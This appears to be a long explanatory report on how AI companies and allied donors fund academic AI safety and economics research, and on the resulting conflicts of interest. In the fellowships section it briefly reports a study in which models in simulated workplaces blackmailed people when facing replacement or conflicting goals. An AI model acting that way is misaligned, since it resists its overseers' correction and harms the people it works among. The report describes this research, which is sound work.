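# AI Company Funding of Academic Safety and Economics Research, and Conflicts of Interest

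## Company money, academic research and conflicts of interest

Companies that build and sell advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, support university research on those models and their effects. Some of the support is cash, and some is in kind, such as computing credits, access to models, data on how customers use them, or staff time. The companies also hire academics, many of whom keep their university posts while on leave. These ties raise particular questions in AI safety research and the economics of AI, because lawmakers, customers and investors use findings from both fields to judge the companies that help pay for the research.

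### What the two fields study

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides this research into four areas. Risk assessment includes testing what a model can do, for example through "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. Development covers how to build models that behave as intended. Control means monitoring a system and intervening once it is in use. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures and misuse that these measures don't prevent. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the contributors to this list of research priorities.

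The economics of AI is the study of how the technology affects jobs, firms, households and productivity. OpenAI's June call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the range of questions: which occupations will shrink or grow, whether employers redesign jobs around AI, who fails to benefit and why, whether adoption concentrates markets in fewer firms, and how to value the time AI saves. The field overlaps with safety research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists labour market effects among the risks of AI, along with cyberattacks and loss of control.

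Findings in AI safety and economics research can change what companies are allowed to do. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws with transparency requirements for AI developers, but most risk management is still voluntary, and legislators deciding whether to go further need evidence. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, says lawmakers are reluctant to act on jobs without more data.

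Research findings can also change what a company is worth. Casper and colleagues write that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a barrier to adoption. The Washington Post has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives both companies a further reason to care about what respected outsiders publish. It is not always obvious which results a company would prefer, because a paper predicting that AI will soon do most office work might please investors but alarm senators.

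### A situation, not an accusation

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. This standard definition comes from a committee on medical research, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009). For a researcher, the primary interest is valid research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate in themselves. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anybody, so saying that a professor has one is not a charge of corruption. A professor who takes a grant from Google has a conflict of interest even if they then publish a result that embarrasses Google.

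A researcher may object that their record shows they would never let money affect their work. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that trying to do so would be intrusive, and that people may not notice the influence on themselves. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about economics, where studies involve many judgement calls. Motivated reasoning, the habit of finding good arguments for the conclusion one wants, can bias those judgements even when researchers are honest.

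The other objection, that readers should ignore a researcher's funding and judge the paper, is harder to dismiss. The committee replied that most of the people a finding affects cannot judge it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This reply is weaker when anyone can download the data and rerun the analysis, since it is then reasonable to ask readers to judge the work on its merits. When the data sit on a company's servers, readers have to take more on trust, and the circumstances in which the researcher worked matter more.

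Barrios and colleagues, who surveyed economists and the American public about conflicted research, wrote short scenarios for several kinds of conflict:

| Kind of conflict | Example from the survey |
| --- | --- |
| Financial | The author of a study of a stock-trading strategy took consulting fees from a company that uses the strategy. |
| Career | An economist who finds that chief executives are underpaid is seeking a seat on a corporate board. |
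| Data access | A study of a digital payments platform relies on data from a credit card company that may review the paper before its release. |
| Intellectual | The author of a new study of taxes and growth had already written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth. |

They also tested political conflicts, such as large donations to a party whose views match the result.

Conflicts over data access are the least familiar kind. With gated data, the owner decides which researchers and topics get access. A researcher who needs the same data for the next paper has a reason not to annoy the owner, even if no money changes hands. The owner has even more power if the contract includes a right to review, which lets it see a paper before release and sometimes delay, change or block it. Intellectual conflicts need not favour companies. For example, a safety researcher who has warned for ten years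 that advanced AI is dangerous has a stake in finding evidence of danger.

Potential conflicts of interest are common in economics research. Barrios and colleagues reviewed the disclosures in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, from 2019 to 2023 and classed 39% of the papers as potentially conflicted. The most common reasons were the use of data with restricted access and formal employment with an interested organisation.

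The list of relevant ties in AI research can be very long. The competing-interests checklist printed with *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers research grants, free computing, access to models, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Researchers must declare these ties whether or not they believe they affected the work. The team declared one member's job at the bank NatWest and about $70 of model access, which a Swiss public grant paid for.

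### From working paper to policy debate

Economists usually first see new research in working papers, which authors circulate before peer review. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit network of economists, publishes the best-known American series. NBER describes the series as its primary means of sharing new findings, and requires authors to disclose financial and other interests that might bear on their work. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) counted 11,718 papers in the series from 2018 through October 2026, or roughly 1,300 a year.

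The authors then submit the paper to a journal, the editor sends it to referees, and the authors revise it, often more than once. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) found that papers take much longer to publish in economics than in the natural sciences, and longer than in other social sciences. It attributed much of the delay to authors' slow revisions. Working papers matter so much because publication takes so long that many authors release them, according to an abstract by Lusher, Yang and Carrell reproduced in the blog post *Slow economists, crowding each other out* (2021).

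*Publishing Economics* is itself a fair example of economics publishing. It came out as an NBER working paper in August 2021, had been accepted by a journal by June 2022, and appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024. It also contains a small, properly declared conflict of interest. Among other remedies, the paper proposes no-revision policies like the one at the journal *Economic Inquiry*, and Wilson was then that journal's salaried editor, as a note on the working paper's cover discloses. The proposal may be good, and readers who know about the job can decide how much weight to give it.

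Under the terms in NBER's *Working Papers*, US government employees and journalists can read recent papers free of charge, without waiting for journal publication. The papers are not allowed to recommend policies, so economists' recommendations reach policymakers in other ways. Kate Conlow described the usual ones in *ProMarket* in 2026: agencies hire academic economists as advisers, legislators call them as witnesses, and their articles and interviews shape public debate. Her opening example is a 200-page study of the beef industry that the US Department of Agriculture commissioned from university economists in 2021. The study largely played down the market power of the four big meatpackers, and several contributors had ties to the industry.

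Economists sometimes issue public statements instead of papers. In July 2026 more than 200 of them signed a short statement urging preparation for AI's effects on the economy. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists four economists as organisers, including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. By the end of the month, Tiku had described Korinek as one of two professors who had recently joined Anthropic while on leave from their universities.

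Publishing is faster in machine learning, the part of computer science that produces most technical AI safety research, and journals matter much less. Researchers post a preprint, a complete paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, on a public server such as arXiv, and others may cite it within days. They submit papers for peer review to annual conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reviewers decide within a few months, and an accepted conference paper counts towards hiring and promotion much as a journal article does in economics.

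Companies are authors as well as sponsors in this system. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites earlier work on the rising share of top-conference papers that have authors from the largest technology firms. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links participation in elite AI conferences to specialised hardware and large-scale computing, which many universities lack.

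Legislators can therefore see a finding in either field before it has been peer reviewed. Companies can also publish their own findings. In July 2026 Google released a report that found AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and Tiku noted that major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines.

### Why outsiders need the companies

Anyone checking AI companies' claims about their products soon needs information or models that the companies own. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders mostly lack developers' knowledge of the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a university laboratory cannot build its own to check a published result. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they sell.

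Economists have a similar problem with data. Soumaya Keynes (2026) points out in a *Financial Times* column that the AI laboratories hold detailed records of how people use AI, which are crucial for estimating its economic effects. The newspaper *Al Bayan* carried the column in Arabic under a title meaning *Are Economists Falling into the "Money and Data" Trap?*

AI companies have a stake in what this research finds. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology differs from most other global scientific problems because the industry that evidence might lead governments to regulate also generates and controls the data, and pays for much of the research. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the issue for universities as whether they can still test claims without depending on the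 firms they are evaluating.

This dependence has limits. Safety researchers can study open-weight models, which anyone may download, without a company's permission, although Casper and colleagues say these lag the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. Economists may need usage records less than the demand for them suggests. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, told Tiku that researchers cannot tell from such records whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. They could tell by watching a company redesign its workflow to eliminate the job, which requires the employer's cooperation more than OpenAI's.

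Keynes found cautious optimism among economists who work with the laboratories, many of whom think the conflicts are manageable. One researcher told her that the available grants are too small to make a leading academic alter or suppress a result, and that academics have reputations to protect. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said his team had published its method for measuring disruption to the labour market in advance so that it could not later hide bad news. Keynes also judged the AI laboratories more willing to share data than earlier technology companies were. Barrios and colleagues worry about trust, but they say contact with industry can directly benefit research and do not recommend a ban.

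These are good reasons to doubt that companies routinely buy conclusions, but they have less bearing on which studies get done or whether readers learn who helped. Keynes herself asks why a laboratory would publicise research showing that its products make work less valuable or more exhausting. Disclosure in social media research has been poor. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' disclosure rules covered, and fewer than half of those articles disclosed the ties.

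### Four points of influence

A company can influence outside research without anyone falsifying a result, by choosing the question, controlling the data, controlling publication or offering future jobs. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange, the programme behind the June 2026 call for proposals, illustrates all four, and the same questions apply to Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

OpenAI invited research on ten core questions and said it would judge proposals partly on their relevance to its own team's priorities. Several of the questions, including those on job displacement and market concentration, could produce unwelcome answers, and OpenAI said it would consider other topics. But a funder can shift a whole literature, even if every researcher in it is honest, just by choosing people whose interests and methods already tend towards findings it likes. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues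 discuss this as "industrial selection".

The company that controls the data determines which claims anyone can test. Researchers in the Exchange get approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI rules out sharing conversations under any circumstances. Privacy is a sound reason for that rule, but it still means that outside economists work with what OpenAI has approved.

OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but to publish a paper they must take it through an agreed review path. OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A check for context could cover almost anything, unlike the narrow check for private data. OpenAI did not specify whether it could hold back a paper it disliked, and left the binding terms to individual agreements.

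The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence people who have never taken a company's money. OpenAI's web page for the Exchange lists professors from Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School as economists in residence, and doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard Business School as visiting researchers. Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor and a lead writer of the Singapore document, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT have some thought of working for Anthropic one day, and that knowing companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Such career incentives are hard to disclose, as Barrios and colleagues observe, because an author who only hopes for a job has no payment or contract to report.

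## How company money reaches AI safety research

AI companies announce fairly small grants for outside safety research, usually $2 million to $10 million for a whole programme. Much larger sums come from foundations and from people who made fortunes in technology, some of whom own shares in AI companies. These sums are also harder to trace, because a paper normally names the organisation that paid the researcher but not that organisation's funders.

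The last column of this table describes common practice, since authors and publishers settle the wording between them.

| Channel | Who chooses the project | What the recipient owes | What a paper usually shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct grant | Company staff | The promised output, often a public dataset or test | The company's name |
| Computing credits and model access | Company staff, from applications | Compliance with the company's usage policies | A line of thanks, if anything |
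| Fellowship | Company mentors, together with the fellow | Full-time work and a paper or similar output | The fellowship, as the author's affiliation |
| Gift to a university centre | The centre and its professors | Whatever the gift agreement requires, which is rarely public | The centre, and sometimes the donor |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers and reviewers | The proposed research | The fund, but seldom its donors |
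| Company foundation | Foundation staff | The proposed research | The foundation's name |
| Donations by founders, investors and staff | The charity or grantmaker that receives them | Usually nothing to the donor | The charity or grantmaker |

### Grants and computing credits

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants" for technical research on aligning very capable models, open to academics, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. OpenAI dissolved its internal Superalignment team in May 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

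A later OpenAI programme offered up to $2 million in total for research into AI and mental health (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). The company received more than 1,000 applications, and a panel of its own researchers and experts picked the winners. OpenAI wanted datasets, tests or insights that could inform its own safety work as well as the wider field.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a bigger programme on a similar subject, with $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, including how models handle long conversations in which signs of distress appear gradually. ICTworks put typical grants at $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Grantees also get model access and technical support. They work independently and must publish their tests as open-source projects, which Anthropic's competitors can also use.

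Anthropic also published guidance on what makes such a test rigorous. Much of the advice, such as involving clinicians, is hard to object to. Anthropic wants tests to count excessive refusals as failures, along with harmful answers. This suits Anthropic because its customers dislike refusals, but it also makes for a better test, since otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

Credits are a cheaper form of support and can reach many more people. They pay for use of a company's application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's software send requests to a model. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of credits, which expire after 12 months, and asks them to read its sharing and publication policy before applying. That amount matters little to a large laboratory but may determine whether a graduate student can run an experiment. According to Anthropic's *What is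 the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company gives free credits for work on safety topics "that we consider high priority".

Companies sometimes require more of recipients than good conduct. Anthropic requires scientists in a separate programme to take part in surveys and interviews, and the programme's rules allow the company to study the transcripts and publish anonymised findings.

OpenAI's largest commitments to universities are not specifically for safety. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its NextGenAI programme would provide $50 million in funding, computing and credits in partnership with 15 research institutions. In July 2026 the company began offering researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, and said the offer would eventually reach 100,000 of them. The offer was part of a $250 million science initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT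 for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Safety researchers who use these tools may not think of them as funding or remember to mention them in a paper.

### Fellowships

Fellowships bring outside researchers closest to a company. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on questions that match its research priorities. Anthropic researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, for a total of roughly $127,000 over the four months.

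By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part in the fellowship. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from it, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full time. The programme is partly a way to assess potential employees, and Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may show they would fit in at the company.

The resulting papers do not simply promote the company. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated workplaces and found that models from several developers behaved harmfully, including by blackmailing people, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Anthropic said in its first call for applicants that fellows would not officially be employees, but their papers commonly list the fellowship as an affiliation, which makes this tie easier to spot than most.

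OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and OpenAI expects them to produce substantial work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get API credits but no access to internal systems, so their access lets them study little that a paying customer could not.

The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI publicised the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, and questioned whether outside fellows could replace research inside the company. The timing proves little, since a programme with a host, dates and a workspace takes more than a few hours to arrange. But the question is fair, because people without access to internal systems cannot do the same work as the dissolved teams.

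### Pooled funds

A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and its managers choose which projects to support. This can stop any one company from picking its own critics, although that depends largely on who runs the fund.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. With Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, they put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over, so an industry body now manages a fund for research on its members' products.

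The same announcement listed 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total. The winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, included Caltech, Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal for donations to a different funder, says the AI Safety Fund focuses on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and tests for dangerous capabilities. It argues that companies are already strong in these areas and neglect others, such as alignment theory. At least six of the fund's 11 project titles concern red-teaming, benchmarks or evaluations, which mostly fits the focus the appeal describes. The exceptions include a study of how groups of AI agents might punish bad behaviour among themselves.

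The Alignment Project keeps companies further from funding decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from public, charitable and corporate backers, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figures for the other companies. Google is not listed as a funder, but a Google DeepMind scientist sits on the advisory board.

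The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant round that drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The organisers shortlisted 101 applications, then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects received grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

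OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed more of the already vetted projects to go ahead. This is credible because the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners on the same day as OpenAI's contribution, after the reviewers had finished. It is less clear whether the arrangement will last. In February the government promised a second round that summer, but according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

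### Company foundations and the Youth AI Safety Institute

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The term covers protection against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. It expected to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year. Much of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will have more to spend on the risks of AI if OpenAI does well.

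The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use and publishes the results. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, launched the Institute in May 2026. The Institute started with a $20 million annual budget, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Other funders include Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers.

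Common Sense Media acknowledges on the Institute's website that some of its funders make products it tests, and says it keeps complete editorial independence. In its launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) described a conflict-of-interest policy that bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the advisory board. Former technology executives may serve, and one adviser used to run AI at Apple and search at Google.

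Tech Policy Press reported that Common Sense had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Common Sense was already assessing chatbots before it launched the Institute, so these ratings are weak evidence of how it will treat its funders. It also had a political tie to OpenAI. In January 2026, it announced that the two organisations would back a single California ballot measure on children's AI safety in place of their competing ones (Common Sense Media, 2026).

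Some of the Institute's work now takes place at Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing New Research Initiative Focused on AI and Youth Safety* (2026) said that a new Common Sense Media "Catalyst Fund" would support research teams led by Harvard faculty. It named Common Sense and the Institute but none of the Institute's corporate funders. Common Sense has many other donors, so company money may not have reached Harvard. Even so, a Harvard paper could accurately acknowledge the Catalyst Fund and leave readers unaware that two AI developers help fund the centre's partner.

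### Founders, investors and staff

The largest source of future funding may be Anthropic's co-founders and employees. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The co-founders have not said which organisations will benefit, and the money may never arrive. Anthropic also offers to match employees' donations of shares.

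Some of this wealth will probably go to AI safety, because many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good and from which many safety nonprofits grew. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's February 2026 version, has written that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers.

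Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it had also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees.

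Some early investors in AI companies also fund safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, he is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices and consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. Tallinn may have had no influence on these scores, since someone who thinks one company is more careful than its rivals might both invest in it and fund researchers who judge companies by similar standards.

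### The dispute over Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. It advises wealthy donors on which grants to make, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most of its money therefore does not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the dispute over Coefficient Giving is mainly about its relationships with Anthropic.

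According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that might work against their developers, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

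The critical essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* put Coefficient's spending on AI safety at about $336 million since 2017. That figure is badly out of date, because Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Elsewhere the essay wrongly gives $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011. Transformer's comparison with the Anthropic pledges implies a lifetime total of around $4 billion.

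The essay's estimate that Coefficient provides 30% to 40% of tracked safety funding is more plausible. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The calculation is rough because the categories may not match exactly.

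Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky and Moskovitz. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He had earlier served on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

Further links run through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, written before Open Philanthropy changed its name, shows that GiveWell's chief executive sat on Open Philanthropy's board and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on GiveWell's. Amodei recused herself from GiveWell board decisions about two of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, and about the organisations those trustees lead.

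Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is more cautious. It reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient's grants, but argues that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and others whose interests may overlap with their grants. The legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or require the investigator to step aside. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. A grantmaker who was a close friend of Karnofsky would have to declare the friendship if a grant might affect Karnofsky's interests.

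The safeguards have gaps. Staff make these declarations to colleagues, so outsiders cannot check them, and the policy covers Coefficient's team but not the donors it advises. Coefficient has also sped up its grantmaking, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. In one case, it approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is useful in a field that changes this fast, but it leaves fewer people and less time to notice a conflict.

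Coefficient largely accepts the complaint about concentration. In its 2025 appeal, it conceded that a large share of the money came from it and Good Ventures, and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". It said many of its top grantees want each funder to provide only a minority of their budget. It also told Transformer that it was working with more donors besides Good Ventures. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so its coverage of the dispute also has a conflict of interest.

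Elmore's accusation is hard to test. A funder trying to protect Anthropic would reject a group that wants to stop the company's work, but so would a funder that thought a pause was unwise or unachievable. Many people at Coefficient, Anthropic and the safety nonprofits know one another and broadly agree about the problem. Their agreement could shape grants without anyone at Anthropic asking for a favour, and a recusal policy would do little to prevent that.

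### Public money and unreported gifts

Public programmes for AI safety research are small beside this philanthropy. The Alignment Project, which mixes public and private money, is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The US National Science Foundation's safety programme came to $10.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and it also had a private partner, Open Philanthropy. These figures understate the public contribution, because governments also pay for their own AI safety institutes and for general computer science, some of which is useful for safety.

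The companies' own announced grants are also modest. OpenAI's 2023 grants, mental health programme and gift to the Alignment Project, together with Anthropic's wellbeing grants and the whole AI Safety Fund, add up to about $35 million. Coefficient committed ten times as much in August 2026. But the $35 million excludes fellowships, credits, the OpenAI Foundation and any unannounced grants.

Nobody outside the companies can work out how much they give to AI safety research in total. American universities must tell the federal government about large foreign gifts, but not about gifts from American companies. Common Sense Media names the Youth AI Safety Institute's funders without saying how much each gave.

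Nonprofits' tax filings give only limited information about where their money comes from. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, though it still spent millions. The filing did not identify the donors or explain the drop, which might only reflect the timing of a large grant. Gifts from individual AI company employees are even harder to trace, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the field's budget already comes from sales of AI company shares.

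## How company money reaches economists

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google run their own programmes for economists who study AI, so their money is easier to trace than AI safety funding, much of which passes through foundations and pooled funds. The largest of these programmes, Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, is far bigger than the safety grants the companies themselves have announced.

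| Programme | What it offers | Who can receive it | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and usage data | Researchers with strong empirical skills | 19 people on 14 projects |
| OpenAI economists in residence | A part-time place on OpenAI's team | Professors | Three |
| Anthropic research awards, 2025 | $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of credits | Economists, data scientists and doctoral students | 20 to 50 planned |
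| Anthropic research fund, 2026 | Mostly $5 million to $30 million, never under $1 million | Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits | None named by late November 2026 |
| Microsoft AI Economy Institute | A fellowship, with no amount announced | Researchers who answer its calls for proposals | 23 in the 2026 cohort |
| Google visiting fellows | Work with Google's teams on original research | Leading economists | David Autor of MIT, among others |
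| Google.org Digital Futures Fund | $15 million added in April 2026 | Think tanks and universities, mostly by invitation | Institutions on several continents |

### OpenAI's Exchange

OpenAI (2026) accepted applications to its Economic Research Exchange from 8 June to 5 July and posted the first cohort on 5 August. Each project gets a single grant of $25,000, which co-authors share, and $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor. Projects last from two to 12 months. A six-month project therefore receives $70,000 in total, and a 12-month project receives $115,000.

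In the 12-month case, almost four-fifths of the money pays for the assistant, because OpenAI wants outside teams to do the hands-on analysis without asking its economists for custom data extracts. The data come with confidentiality and review terms and are probably worth more to many applicants than the cash.

OpenAI limited proposals to three pages and gave priority to applicants who had already published on their chosen subject or had unusual data of their own. Those it selects must agree on milestones, show OpenAI's economists their intermediate findings, and produce at least one piece of writing. Because a memo is enough, a researcher can meet the terms without releasing a public paper.

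OpenAI's web page for the cohort lists 14 projects and 19 researchers. Four of the researchers are at Harvard, and others are at Berkeley, Chicago, Columbia and Yale. The list also includes Germán Reyes of Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, and Yasuhiro Tamba of Seinan Gakuin University in Japan. If every project received the standard package, the cohort would cost OpenAI between $560,000 and $1.6 million. The company called its published terms preliminary, so the actual agreements may differ.

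The three economists in residence have a closer relationship with OpenAI. Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School keep their professorships while working part-time on the company's team, where they lead their own research and advise on OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't state on the page whether or how much it pays them. A reader who sees only "Northwestern University" under Liang's name on a paper wouldn't know about the OpenAI post unless the disclosure statement mentioned it.

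### Anthropic's move to large grants

In June 2025, Anthropic began offering awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical studies of AI's economic effects, plus $5,000 in Claude credits and advice on analysing the company's data. It asked recipients to share their findings within six months, and said the awards particularly suited academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students.

*Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company planned 20 to 50 of these grants. Fifty grants at the maximum amount would have cost $2.5 million in cash. Sarah Heck, then head of policy programmes and partnerships, said she wanted the programme to be as "politically agnostic" as possible and to support economists of varied ideological backgrounds.

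A year later, on 10 June 2026, Anthropic announced a commitment of $200 million, 80 times as much. It also released new policy proposals and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on supporting people who lose work to AI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, described the sum as an initial investment and found few details about it that day. Anthropic published the details in July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund will mainly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million and will make no direct grant below $1 million.

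At those sizes, $200 million would pay for only about seven projects at $30 million each, or 40 at $5 million each. A few grants between $1 million and $5 million would raise the number of projects, and grants above $30 million, which Anthropic also allows, would lower it.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It thinks its money can achieve most in ambitious projects, and it had found many small grants hard to manage at once. The first reason makes sense because Anthropic wants the fund to test policies on real people, through randomised trials and pilots of retraining, guaranteed jobs and long-term unconditional incomes. Giving 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years costs $36 million, excluding the cost of the research. Much of the fund may therefore go to trial participants, and the $200 million overstates how much money will reach researchers.

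The new rules exclude most of the people for whom Anthropic designed the old awards. Individuals can't apply, although a professor may lead a project if their institution applies. A doctoral student who needs $30,000 for a survey can't get it from the fund. Middlebury College could technically apply, but only with a project almost nine times the size of OpenAI's largest standard package. The new programme is also of little use to economists who work on theory, or who need only a dataset and some time.

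Some small projects may still get money indirectly. Anthropic said it was interested in partners that could run a programme of small pilots, and such a partner might pass money on to individual researchers. Readers of the resulting papers might then notice only the partner's name, as already happens with pooled funds for AI safety.

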